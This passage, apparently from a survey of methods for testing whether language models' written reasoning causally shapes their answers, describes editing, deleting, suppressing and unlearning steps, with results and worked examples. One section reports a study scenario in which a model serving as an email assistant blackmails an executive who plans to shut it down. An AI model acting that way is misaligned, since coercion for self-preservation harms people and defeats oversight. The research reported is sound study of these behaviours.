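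Their score for this is the difference between how fast the forced answers gain accuracy over the trace and how fast the monitor does. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.505 on MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. On the same benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.334 and 0.185. On an MMLU question about the meaning of "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe had given one option a probability above 90% from the start.

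Boppana and colleagues conclude that task difficulty matters most, whereas Scalena and colleagues found a stronger effect of model family. Differences in the questions they used may explain much of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that the model could answer correctly without a reasoning trace, which removed the easy recall questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning.

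Some second thoughts are genuine. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations were less than half as common per step when the probe was confident throughout. However, wording alone is a poor guide to which second thoughts are genuine. Scalena and colleagues found openings such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine models on seven benchmarks. They tracked the probability of the correct answer at each step using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into probabilities for the next token. They then looked for mismatches between this probability and what the trace had stated so far. Of 168,302 mismatches, 58% came after the probability had stabilised. They report that the model's internal answer never changed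 during these steps, but that is nearly true by definition, since a step is included only if the probability moves by less than 0.02.

Li and colleagues say their labels measure timing, not causal importance, and their interventions show why the distinction matters. They expected the answer to depend on steps with a large jump in probability, so that cutting the trace there would lower accuracy. Instead, accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than when they cut one or two steps away. Cutting at a step labelled as post-commitment also gave higher accuracy than a nearby cut, by 2.8 points overall, but made almost no difference on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond.

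Swapping the text of post-commitment steps for text from other traces lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 2.0 points for the same swap at a neighbouring step. The post-commitment labels seem to identify text that matters less, although most single steps mattered little in this test.

### Why plans get too little credit

The probability of an answer jumps when the answer becomes available, but the step that made the model likely to reach it may have come much earlier. Suppose the weak model in the pencil table sometimes starts with the wrong plan, which is to subtract 5 from 12 and then multiply by 3, giving 21. Suppose 95% of rollouts end in 31 after the right plan and only 5% after the wrong one. Step 1 then largely decides the outcome, but early answering still gives it a score of 0.02 because the model can't do the arithmetic without writing it down. Step 2 scores 0.58, even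 though the model nearly always writes it after starting with the right plan.

Bogdan and colleagues found a similar pattern in real traces. They stopped the reasoning after each sentence, had the model answer 100 times, and compared the answer distributions using KL divergence. Sentences containing calculations scored highest on this measure. They also regenerated the reasoning from each sentence onward to measure what they call counterfactual importance, and there planning and backtracking sentences scored higher than calculations.

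The commitment boundary has the same limitation. It marks the point at which the model could give its final answer if forced to stop, but the outcome may have been nearly certain many sentences earlier. The boundary can also come too soon, if the model would often have changed its answer had it continued. To find out when the outcome became likely, an experimenter has to let the model keep writing.

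## Rewriting a step

Early answering shows when a model can answer, but not whether it uses the content of a particular step. In counterfactual editing, an experimenter changes that content and lets the model keep writing.

1. Take a trace that ended in the correct answer and split it into steps.
2. Rewrite one step so that it contains an error, and leave the earlier steps alone.
3. Delete everything after the edited step.
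4. Let the model continue from there to a new answer.
5. Compare the new answer with the original one and with the one that follows from the error.

Lanham and colleagues followed this procedure when they inserted mistakes. In the pencil problem, suppose we change 36 to 46, so the trace now stops at "3 × 12 = 46". The model may ignore the error and answer 31, correct it ("Wait, 3 × 12 is 36") and answer 31, or carry it forward and answer 41. An answer of 41 is strong evidence that the answer depends on step 2, but an answer of 31 is much harder to interpret.

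### Easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu (2026) ran this test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024. They used GSM8K, the MMLU exam questions and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks such as logic puzzles and tracking shuffled objects. They kept 7,691 questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps, and edited a step 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through each trace.

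They made seven kinds of edit. Two, used on GSM8K traces, changed a calculation by altering a number or swapping an operation such as + for −. The other five, used on the remaining traces, changed the argument by confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right answer, reversing a conclusion, adding a misleading analogy or denying a fact. A language model then helped sort the 21,238 continuations.

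| Collection | Accuracy without edits | Ignored | Corrected aloud | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer starts to depend on its trace as a task approaches the limit of the model's ability. But GSM8K differs from the other two collections in both difficulty and the kind of edit. To separate these effects, they tried text edits on GSM8K and number edits on multistep arithmetic, one of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the share of errors carried forward.

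| Kind of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The rate was higher on the harder task with both kinds of edit. The size of the numerical error made little difference. The rate stayed at 6–9% on GSM8K and 64–68% on multistep arithmetic whether Jia and Mu added 1 to a number or more than doubled it.

The kind of edit also matters, at least on multistep arithmetic, where the model carried number edits forward 46 percentage points more often than text edits. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, number edits had slightly less effect than text edits. Jia and Mu attribute the difference to wrong numbers corrupting the computation only when the task is arithmetic.

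They also fitted a regression, which attributes 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. This probably understates the effect of the kind of edit. The hardest level of their difficulty scale contained only number edits, so the regression could attribute part of that 46-point gap to difficulty. The MMLU results are less confounded, because all subjects share one format and the same five edits. The model carried forward 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

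The 40.9% figure for BIG-Bench Hard is likely too high. Two people labelled 500 continuations by hand, including a random sample of 60. Among the 25 BIG-Bench Hard cases in that sample, they found 6 errors carried forward, while the automatic labels had 11. The scoring software had misread correct answers, usually by picking up a stray "A" from the text. The hand labels still ranked the collections in the same order, with 4 cases out of 27 on MMLU and none out of 8 on GSM8K.

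Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, and on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The models carried forward the following shares of errors.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

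The reasoning-trained model carried far fewer errors forward on the two harder collections, even though it was less accurate than Gemma on all three. Jia and Mu think its training taught it to check its work. But they edited the numbered solution that this model writes after its thinking, so if the thinking stayed in view, the model could instead have copied the right value from it.

### What a recovered answer shows

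According to Jia and Mu, if the model recovers the correct answer despite the edit, the written reasoning did not causally determine the output. That fairly describes the edited run, where the wrong value didn't change the result, but the model may still have used the step in the original run.

In the pencil problem, the prompt still gives 3 boxes of 12, and the edited step still contains "3 × 12". The model might copy 36 from step 2 when it is there, and recompute the product only when the step contains a 46 that looks wrong. That would be another case of preemption. Jia and Mu chose forced continuation partly because the model could recompute the answer if asked for it in a new turn, but the question stays in the model's context with either method.

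This also makes easy and hard tasks harder to compare, because low rates on easy tasks may show only that the model is good at repairing errors, not how it uses correct steps.

A model's recovery from an edited step sometimes shows that it read the step closely. In a large experiment for *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) changed the traces of nine reasoning models at five points. The changes included a wrong reasoning step, a false mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the correct answer, though this is less surprising because the experiment used only problems all nine could solve.

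The traces changed a good deal, in ways that the final answers alone would not show. About 15% of sentences in an ordinary trace expressed doubt. This share jumped after most of the changes, then returned to normal within about five sentences. After one false fact, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. The model QwQ-32B wrote traces that were 18% longer after a false fact and 167% longer after the Wikipedia text.

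Even the line between ignoring an error and correcting it is unclear. Jia and Mu had a language model relabel the 15,336 continuations in which Gemma had recovered, using four versions of the instructions. The share labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. In a typical disputed case, the edited step states that not(True) is True, and Gemma continues with the right value without comment. Under the instructions used for the main results, this counts as a correction made through computation. A stricter version requires Gemma to show that it noticed the error, so the case counts as ignored.

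The two human annotators gave the same label 97.4% of the time, and their labels matched the stricter version best. This settles how to apply the definition, but we still can't tell from the text whether the model registered the false claim before overriding it. Asking the model may not help much. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites two studies that altered models' reasoning and then asked the models whether anyone had changed it. Both found only modest detection rates, and models tend to answer yes to such questions.

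The share of errors carried forward does not depend on the judge's instructions, so it is the safer number to report. But Jia and Mu count any wrong answer as an error carried forward, even one that does not follow from the edit. They found that on GSM8K, 38% of the edit's new wording reappeared in the continuation when the answer was wrong and 27% when the model ignored the error, a fairly small difference.

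Some of the edits also give the model an answer to copy. On MMLU, confidently asserting a wrong option led to errors 31.0% of the time, while denying a fact did so only 8.5% of the time. A model that adopts a stated answer is deferring to the text rather than reasoning with it. When Jia and Mu inserted a confident wrong answer or a similar claim into Llama's GSM8K traces, Llama wrote nothing further 97.7% of the time, apparently because it took the claim as its final answer.

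Rewriting can also change an answer without introducing any error. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace up to a given point while preserving its meaning. This lowered accuracy more consistently than any of their other changes. The paraphrases removed much of the hedging, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt at about half the usual rate. When the paraphrase came early, four of the models wrote traces about 60% shorter. An experiment that inserts an error therefore needs a control in which the same step is reworded but still correct.

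### Altering the numbers

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, used editing to score each step. They shift the numbers in the step by 1 to 3 in either direction, delete the later steps and make the model answer at once. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered.

Let y be the answer the model gives after the full trace, C the earlier steps and s the step being scored, with a prime marking the altered versions. The True-Thinking Score is

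$$\mathrm{TTS}(s)=\tfrac12\Big(\big|p(y\mid C,s)-p(y\mid C,s')\big|+\big|p(y\mid C',s)-p(y\mid C',s')\big|\Big).$$

The first difference measures whether the step is necessary when the earlier steps are correct. The second measures whether the correct step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are wrong. Zhao and colleagues take absolute values so a step that misleads the model also counts as used.

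Here is an invented example for step 4 of the pencil problem, the check.

| Steps 1–3 | Probability of 31 after the original check | After an altered check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Numbers altered | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

The score is half of 0.48, or 0.24. With the earlier steps intact, the check seems to have almost no effect, because the model can get 31 from step 3. Altering step 3 removes that source and shows that the model can also use the check. The score can therefore detect some overdetermined steps that ordinary single-step tests miss.

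Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6. In the AIME traces of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

Two results suggest that the score reflects a real difference between steps. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy on MATH, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is weak evidence because the high-scoring steps probably include many that state the answer. The second result is stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference in activations between high- and low-scoring steps and added it to altered steps that the 7-billion-parameter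 model had disregarded. At the most effective layer, this made 55% of the model's correct answers wrong on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size.

A low score doesn't justify calling a step "decorative." The model has to answer immediately, so the score understates how much plans matter, as it does in early answering. Zhao and colleagues also delete steps without numbers instead of altering them, so those steps get a different test.

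Altering the context can also fail to remove the answer. In one of their examples, a model simplifies an expression to cot x and then checks the result, and the check scores almost exactly zero. But "cot x" contains no number to alter, so the answer stays in the earlier steps even in the altered version. The model can read it there both times, so the second half of the score adds no information.

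### Early and late edits

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that steps lose their influence late in a trace. They also corrupt one step, delete the later ones and measure the answer at once. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. If m is the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds that of the best alternative, their score is

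$$\mathrm{NLDD}=100\times\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

They first divide each margin by a constant specific to the model to make models comparable, but this constant cancels in the ratio. A score of 100 means the whole margin disappeared, and a negative score means the model became more confident in the correct answer.

Ye and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, a bracket-matching task and PrOntoQA, which asks for deductions about invented categories. They averaged the scores at each position and called the position with the highest average the reasoning horizon. They place it 70–85% of the way through the trace and suggest that a model could omit the steps after it.

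The evidence for a general decline is thin. The peaks Ye and colleagues list run from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16, or 63% to 100% of the way through the trace. For two of the three models, the peak on PrOntoQA was the last step, so no later steps remained in which influence could decline. They also acknowledge that a low score could mean either that the model relies little on the step or that the earlier steps are already enough.

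Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on PrOntoQA while answering 99% of the questions correctly. Ye and colleagues infer that the written reasoning distracted the model from an answer it had already computed. But they corrupted one step and also deleted the later ones, so the gain in confidence may have come from the shorter trace.

Other experiments seem to disagree about where edits matter most. Jia and Mu found that Gemma carried forward 33.5% of errors inserted a quarter of the way through, but only 22.5% of those inserted three-quarters of the way through. Von Recum and colleagues also found that early changes did more damage, but Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher.

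The difference in procedure probably explains much of this. When the model continues writing, an early error has more steps to spread through. In Jia and Mu's data, the rate rose from 19.7% with one or two steps remaining to 41.0% with nine or more. When the model must answer immediately, late steps have more influence on the answer because they contain it or come close to it.

### Text the model would not write

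The main objection to counterfactual editing is that the edited text is off-policy. A reliable model almost never writes "3 × 12 = 46" by itself, so it may react to how odd the text is. The experiment would then measure how the model handles foreign text, which may differ from how it uses its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues tried to limit the problem by discarding edits to which the model assigned a much lower probability than the original text.

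Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters. In their main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs, the model blackmails the executive. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as ones expressing doubt or ethical concern, and measured how often the blackmail rate changed. They ran a similar test on whistleblowing.

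The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models' traces, or taken from the same model's traces in other runs. All three kinds had effects near zero on the final decision. To get on-policy sentences, Macar and colleagues had the model continue repeatedly from the chosen point and kept the sentences that expressed the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing.

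The sentences transplanted from the same model match its style but not the context, so their failure suggests that an inserted sentence has to fit the surrounding reasoning. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write insertions using the model's token probabilities, and these too were less effective than resampled sentences. Screening edits for how surprising they are may therefore not be enough.

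Some of the gap may, however, come from differences in what the sentences mean. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular idea in the trace, while the handwritten "But I'm not sure" could go anywhere. The model did respond to the off-policy text. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan in the next few lines 64.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for resampled ones. The two kinds of sentence differed more in how often they changed the final decision.

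The pattern also differed on MATH problems, where handwritten sentences shifted the model's immediate plan more often than resampled ones did (64.7% versus 55.1%). Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Their results therefore give more reason for caution when editing a model's reasoning about a decision than when editing its mathematics.

An unnatural edit is the right test when developers need to know whether a model will follow text it did not write, even text it would be unlikely to produce. Jia and Mu's examples are a faulty tool output, a retrieved document, another agent's reasoning and text planted by an attacker.

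Rewriting a step can also be the right way to test whether a model uses a specific value. Sampling will rarely produce a 46 in step 2, but an experimenter can write one in and count how often the model answers 41. If it often does, and it still answers 31 when the step is correctly reworded, the model is using the number. If it rarely answers 41, we can conclude little about the original run. To estimate how much a step normally contributes, an experimenter needs to sample replacements from the model itself. Even then, the model may bring the original idea back later, a tendency that Macar and colleagues measure as resilience.

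## Removing a step

An experimenter can remove a step by deleting its text, preventing later tokens from attending to it, or training the model to unlearn the information in the step. Unlike rewriting, removal doesn't require replacement text, which the model may be unlikely to generate itself.

Most removal tests keep the later steps unchanged, so they measure a direct effect. Removal doesn't fully avoid odd text either. Deleting step 2 of the pencil problem, for instance, leaves a 36 in step 3 that no earlier line explains.

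### Searching for a small set that is enough

Nikankin and colleagues delete sets of steps. They considered replacing the steps instead, but another model would have had to write many replacements that fit together. Any change in the answer might also have come from the new text. They aim to find the shortest set of steps that passes two tests.

The sufficiency test asks whether the kept steps lead to the right answer. Let x be the prompt, T the kept steps, σ a phrase that elicits an answer, such as "So the answer is", and a* the correct answer. The experimenter samples K = 5 answers $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_K$ and counts how many are right:

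$$\mathrm{Sufficiency}(T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat a_k(x,T,\sigma)=a^*\big].$$

The attainability test asks whether the model might plausibly have written the kept steps by themselves. It uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model (the exponential of the average negative log probability per token). If o is the full trace,

$$\mathrm{Attainability}(T)=1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(T\mid x)-\mathrm{PPL}(o\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(\sigma a^*\mid x)-\mathrm{PPL}(o\mid x)}.$$

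A score of 1 means the kept steps are as natural as the full trace, and 0 means they are as surprising as a bare correct answer to a hard problem. Suppose the full trace has a perplexity of 1.5, the bare answer 11.5 and the kept steps 3.0. Attainability is then 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85. Nikankin and colleagues require at least 0.8 on both tests, so these steps would pass, although their perplexity is twice that of the full trace. The exact threshold seems to matter little. On MATH-500, thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 gave sets of kept steps of about the same size, and only 0.99 made them clearly larger.

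Their greedy search has five stages.

1. Drop every step that states the answer or is sufficient by itself.
2. Find the shortest opening stretch of the trace that passes both tests, and discard the rest.
3. Rank the steps in that stretch by importance.
4. Delete the lowest-ranked step. If what remains passes both tests, keep the deletion. Otherwise restore the step and move on to the next.
5. Stop when no single deletion passes.

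In the pencil problem, the first stage would drop step 3, and very likely step 2 as well, since a recent model can subtract 5 from 36 without writing anything. Nikankin and colleagues discard a trace if the remaining steps no longer lead to the right answer. On HARP, a collection of 4,780 mathematics problems, this removed about two-thirds of the otherwise eligible traces from their three DeepSeek models.

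They compared three ways of ranking the steps. The first uses gradients, which estimate how much the probabilities of a later step's tokens would change if the numbers representing an earlier step changed slightly. The second has a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rank the steps, and the third puts them in random order. The gradient and Gemini versions also start by dropping steps that seem to have little influence. The table gives the average percentage of the opening stretch that remained at the end.

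| Model | HARP, gradient | HARP, random | HARP, Gemini | MATH-500, gradient | MATH-500, random | MATH-500, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
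| OLMo-3-7B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

For gpt-oss-20b on HARP, this leaves roughly 14 steps out of an average of 96 per trace. The model can therefore give the right answer immediately without most of its written steps, as long as the right few remain.

### What the random order shows

The random order came within about four percentage points of the gradient ranking in every case. For OLMo-3 on HARP it did better, leaving 24.1% of the steps against 26.3%, even though Nikankin and colleagues describe the gradient method as consistently finding the smallest sets. The size of the remaining set evidently depends mostly on the tests after each deletion and much less on the order. The gradient ranking does save time, because its first pass leaves fewer deletions to test.

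The small differences also suggest that a trace usually contains several small sets of steps that are each enough on their own. If there were only one, every order of deletion should end at it. A step can belong to one of these sets and not another, so finding it in one set is only moderate evidence that the model needed it. The sets are not arbitrary, though. Probes trained to recognise the steps kept by the random search were about as accurate on HARP as probes trained on the gradient search's choices.

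Nikankin and colleagues treat importance as a matter of degree and label only the extremes. They call a step important if it remains after the whole gradient search and removable if the first pass drops it. For gpt-oss-20b on HARP, 22% of steps were important, 38% were removable and the other 40% were unlabeled. The labels do not correspond to the apparent purpose of a sentence. "Let's compute vectors" was an important step in one trace, while a sentence in another that summed the numbers up to 26 was removable. An attempt to sort the important steps by function was inconclusive.

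Chance also affects which steps survive. A set of steps that leads to the right answer only 60% of the time has a 34% chance of getting at least four of five samples right. The search runs many such tests and keeps every deletion that passes, so some of the final sets probably have a true accuracy below the 0.8 threshold.

### Scoring every pair of steps

A minimal set doesn't show which steps support which. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called AttriCoT, which deletes one unit at a time and measures the effect on the original text of every later unit. Units are usually paragraphs of the trace or the final answer, but pieces of the prompt count too.

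For each deletion, one forward pass gives the log probability of all the later text. AttriCoT then fits a linear structural model, a set of equations describing how each unit responds when an experimenter removes earlier ones. If $z_j$ is 1 when unit j is present and 0 when it is deleted, the equation for unit t is

$$\ell_t \approx \gamma_t+\sum_{j<t}\beta_{jt}\,z_j,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the average log probability per token of unit t, and $\beta_{jt}$ is the score for the influence of unit j on unit t. A hundred units need about a hundred forward passes, which together score 4,950 pairs.

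Here is an invented example using the first three steps of the pencil problem. Each column gives the average log probability of the original text of one step or of the answer.

| Deleted | Step 2 (36) | Step 3 (31) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Step 1 (the plan) | −0.90 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Step 2 | | −0.60 | −0.03 |
| Step 3 | −0.20 | | −0.50 |

When the experimenter deletes only one unit at a time, the fitted score is the fall in log probability. The influence of step 2 on step 3 is −0.10 − (−0.60) = 0.50. The plan's influence is 0.70 on step 2, 0.05 on step 3 and 0 on the answer, while step 3's influence on the answer is 0.48. If the experimenter had measured only the effect of deletions on the answer, the plan would have appeared to play no role.

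The scores still measure direct effects on fixed text. They indicate that the plan makes step 2 more likely, that step 2 makes step 3 more likely, and so on, but they don't measure how often the answer would differ if the model had started with another plan.

Overdetermination is a problem here too. Suppose the trace also contains step 4, the check, so the model can copy 31 from either step 3 or step 4. Deleting one of these steps might lower the answer's log probability from −0.02 to −0.03, while deleting both might lower it to −0.50. Deleting one step at a time gives each a score of 0.01. If the experimenter also tests deleting the pair, the best linear fit gives each step 0.24. That is more informative, but it still doesn't show that either step is enough on its own.

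A variant called AttriCoT-2x adds as many random pairs as there are units. In a trace of 100 units, any particular pair has only about a 2% chance of being selected, so the variant will usually miss the pair that matters. That may be why it hardly improved on the basic method.

Across the models and datasets tested, a step's influence fell steeply over the next few units and then levelled off. Scoring a step by its average influence on everything after it is therefore misleading, because a step near the end is followed only by nearby units and so gets a high average. When Wei and colleagues averaged this way, scores rose steeply at the end of many traces. They judged these rises an artefact and switched to an average that gives nearby units more weight.

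### A contest scored by deletion

To compare AttriCoT with other methods, Wei and colleagues had each method rank the earlier units by their importance to a given unit. They then deleted the top-ranked unit, the top two, and so on up to 20% of the earlier units, and recorded how far the given unit's log probability fell each time. The score is the area under the curve of these drops, averaged over units and traces. These are the scores on GSM8K for four reasoning models.

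| Method | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Deletion measured by KL divergence | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Zeroing attention in one layer (better of two versions) | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

The method in the second row comes from *Thought Anchors*. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention in their experiments, but the version that Wei and colleagues tested deletes the text, as AttriCoT does. The two methods differ mainly in what they measure. AttriCoT records the log probability of the text the model wrote, while the other method records the change in the whole distribution over possible tokens.

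The comparison favours AttriCoT, because its score is also based on deletion and on the log probability of the original text. When one unit is deleted, no other method can do better, since AttriCoT tries each deletion separately and ranks the most damaging one first. Only deletions of two or more units test it. The result shows that the effects of deleting units one at a time, as AttriCoT measures them, predict the effects of deleting several together, but it is not independent evidence that the model used the top-ranked steps.

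Even on these terms, the lead over KL divergence is sometimes small. For Qwen3-8B it was about 3% on GSM8K, and on the ZebraLogic puzzles KL divergence was slightly ahead. Taking the logarithm of each KL divergence before averaging, as *Thought Anchors* specifies, had a larger effect, lowering the score for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K from 161 to 99.

The attention method in the last row is an approximation that takes little compute. It sets the attention weights on a unit to zero in a single layer, rescales the other weights, and skips any later layers to get an output. Wei and colleagues tried five layers per model and reported the best result. The low scores are a reason to distrust this approximation, but they aren't evidence against blocking attention throughout the model.

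### Blocking attention to a step

In attention suppression, Bogdan and colleagues leave the text in place and prevent every later token from attending to one sentence, in all layers and heads. If the remaining attention weights still sum to one, the model processes each later token as it would if the sentence had been deleted, except that the token keeps its original position number. Suppression has a practical advantage over deletion, because the later tokens stay where they were and the experimenter can compare them one by one. When Wei and colleagues deleted text, characters on either side of the cut sometimes merged into different tokens, so the researchers had to write a new procedure to match up the remaining tokens.

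Bogdan and colleagues run the model over a trace with and without the suppression. For each later token, they calculate the KL divergence between the two probability distributions and take its logarithm, then average over the tokens in a sentence. This average is their score for the direct effect of one sentence on another.

In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposed 20, then converted the number to decimal and got 19. Suppression linked an early sentence about whether a leading zero might affect the count to one 54 sentences later, where the model explains that the counts differ because leading zeros don't count. The connection makes sense, and a reader looking only at neighbouring lines could easily miss it.

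The method assumes that token probabilities capture what a sentence means and that the suppression doesn't make the model behave abnormally. To check the method, Bogdan and colleagues compared its scores with those from regenerating the reasoning, which needs neither assumption. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces and averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

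Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, because regeneration measures total effects and is noisy. The higher figure for nearby sentences fits this explanation, since fewer steps between them could carry an indirect effect. But the agreement is too weak to confirm any particular link. A correlation of 0.20 means one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, and 0.34 means about 12%.

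The main objection, which Bogdan and colleagues raise themselves, is that suppression gives the model input unlike anything in its training. The later text was written with the suppressed sentence available, but the model must now process that text without access to the sentence, which doesn't happen in ordinary traces. Part of the measured change may come from this gap and have little to do with the sentence's content. Suppressing randomly chosen text of a similar kind gives some idea of how large that effect is.

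### Early and late steps in written addition

Dalton (2026) used this kind of control in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. The study applied attention suppression to successive training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, as they added four- and six-digit numbers. The main set contained 202 traces with 5,598 steps, including headings and bullet points. The figures here are for the final checkpoint, after reinforcement learning.

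With the text of the trace held fixed, steps near the end had the largest direct effects on the answer. Suppressing a step in the last fifth of the trace changed the answer's distribution by an average of 0.489 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). In the first four-fifths, the average effect never exceeded 0.107 nats.

Early steps did affect the steps close to them. Suppressing a step changed the distribution for the next one by 1.424 nats on average, but for steps eleven or more places later the change was only 0.022. Dalton considers this pattern consistent with a chain in which early steps influence their neighbours and the last steps influence the answer. That reading is reasonable, but an experiment on fixed text can't show a change passing down the chain. Some of the effect on the next step may also be on its layout and wording, which matter little to the calculation.

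On average, suppressing a step slightly raised the probability of the original answer's tokens, wherever the step came in the trace, so the larger effects on the answer did not make it less likely. An experimenter who reported only the 0.489 might wrongly assume that the late steps supported the answer.

Dalton then kept the suppression on while the model wrote its own continuation. The experiment focused on carries. In adding 47 and 38, a model might write "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1" and then "4 + 3 + 1 = 8". Hiding only the line that uses the carry changed the relevant digit only slightly more often than hiding a random line did. Hiding both that line and the one that produces the carry had a much larger effect. Exact-answer accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when Dalton hid a random pair of lines.

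This looks like overdetermination in a real trace, because the model could probably recover the carry from the earlier line when the later one was missing. Dalton notes that this complicates claims that reasoning is performative, since a step can be unnecessary by itself but still belong to a group that the model needs. But the carry may not explain the whole effect, because hiding both lines also changed digits in other columns and left more answers unfinished.

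### Unlearning what a step states

Deletion and suppression remove a step from the model's context, but the information in that step may still be stored in the model's weights. Suppose a model is asked whether a copper spoon or a rubber band would complete an electric circuit, and one step of its trace is "Copper conducts electricity." Deleting that step probably won't change the answer, because the model learned the fact in training.

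*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called FUR, which removes the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

1. Record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question without a chain of thought.
2. Have the model write a chain of thought, and split it into steps.
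3. Train the model to make one of those steps less probable, with a KL-divergence constraint that limits how far its other predictions move.
4. Ask the question again, still without a chain of thought, and compare the answers.
5. Return to the original weights and repeat for the next step.

The training in the third stage uses negative preference optimization, which treats the chosen text as an example of what not to produce. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a step counts as faithful if unlearning it changes the answer, and a trace counts as faithful if at least one of its steps is faithful.

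Tutek and colleagues tested four models on four collections of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning key steps frequently changed a model's answer. When the altered models wrote new chains of thought, these also supported different answers, which suggests that the training had affected more than the final choice of a letter. The steps that mattered most by this test were a poor match for the ones people found plausible as explanations.

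Unlike deletion, FUR can test whether the model relies on the information in a step even when it writes nothing. If unlearning the fact about copper makes the model choose the rubber band, then the trace stated something the model uses to answer. This is relevant to faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the written sentence had any effect. The model answers without a trace both before and after unlearning, so the sentence could have accurately reported what the model uses and still played no part in producing the answer.

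The two approaches also suit different questions. FUR applies only to questions the model answers the same way with and without its reasoning, because otherwise the answer without a trace is little evidence about the trace. Nikankin and colleagues' filter does nearly the reverse, so almost no question would qualify for both experiments, and their results can't directly confirm or contradict each other.

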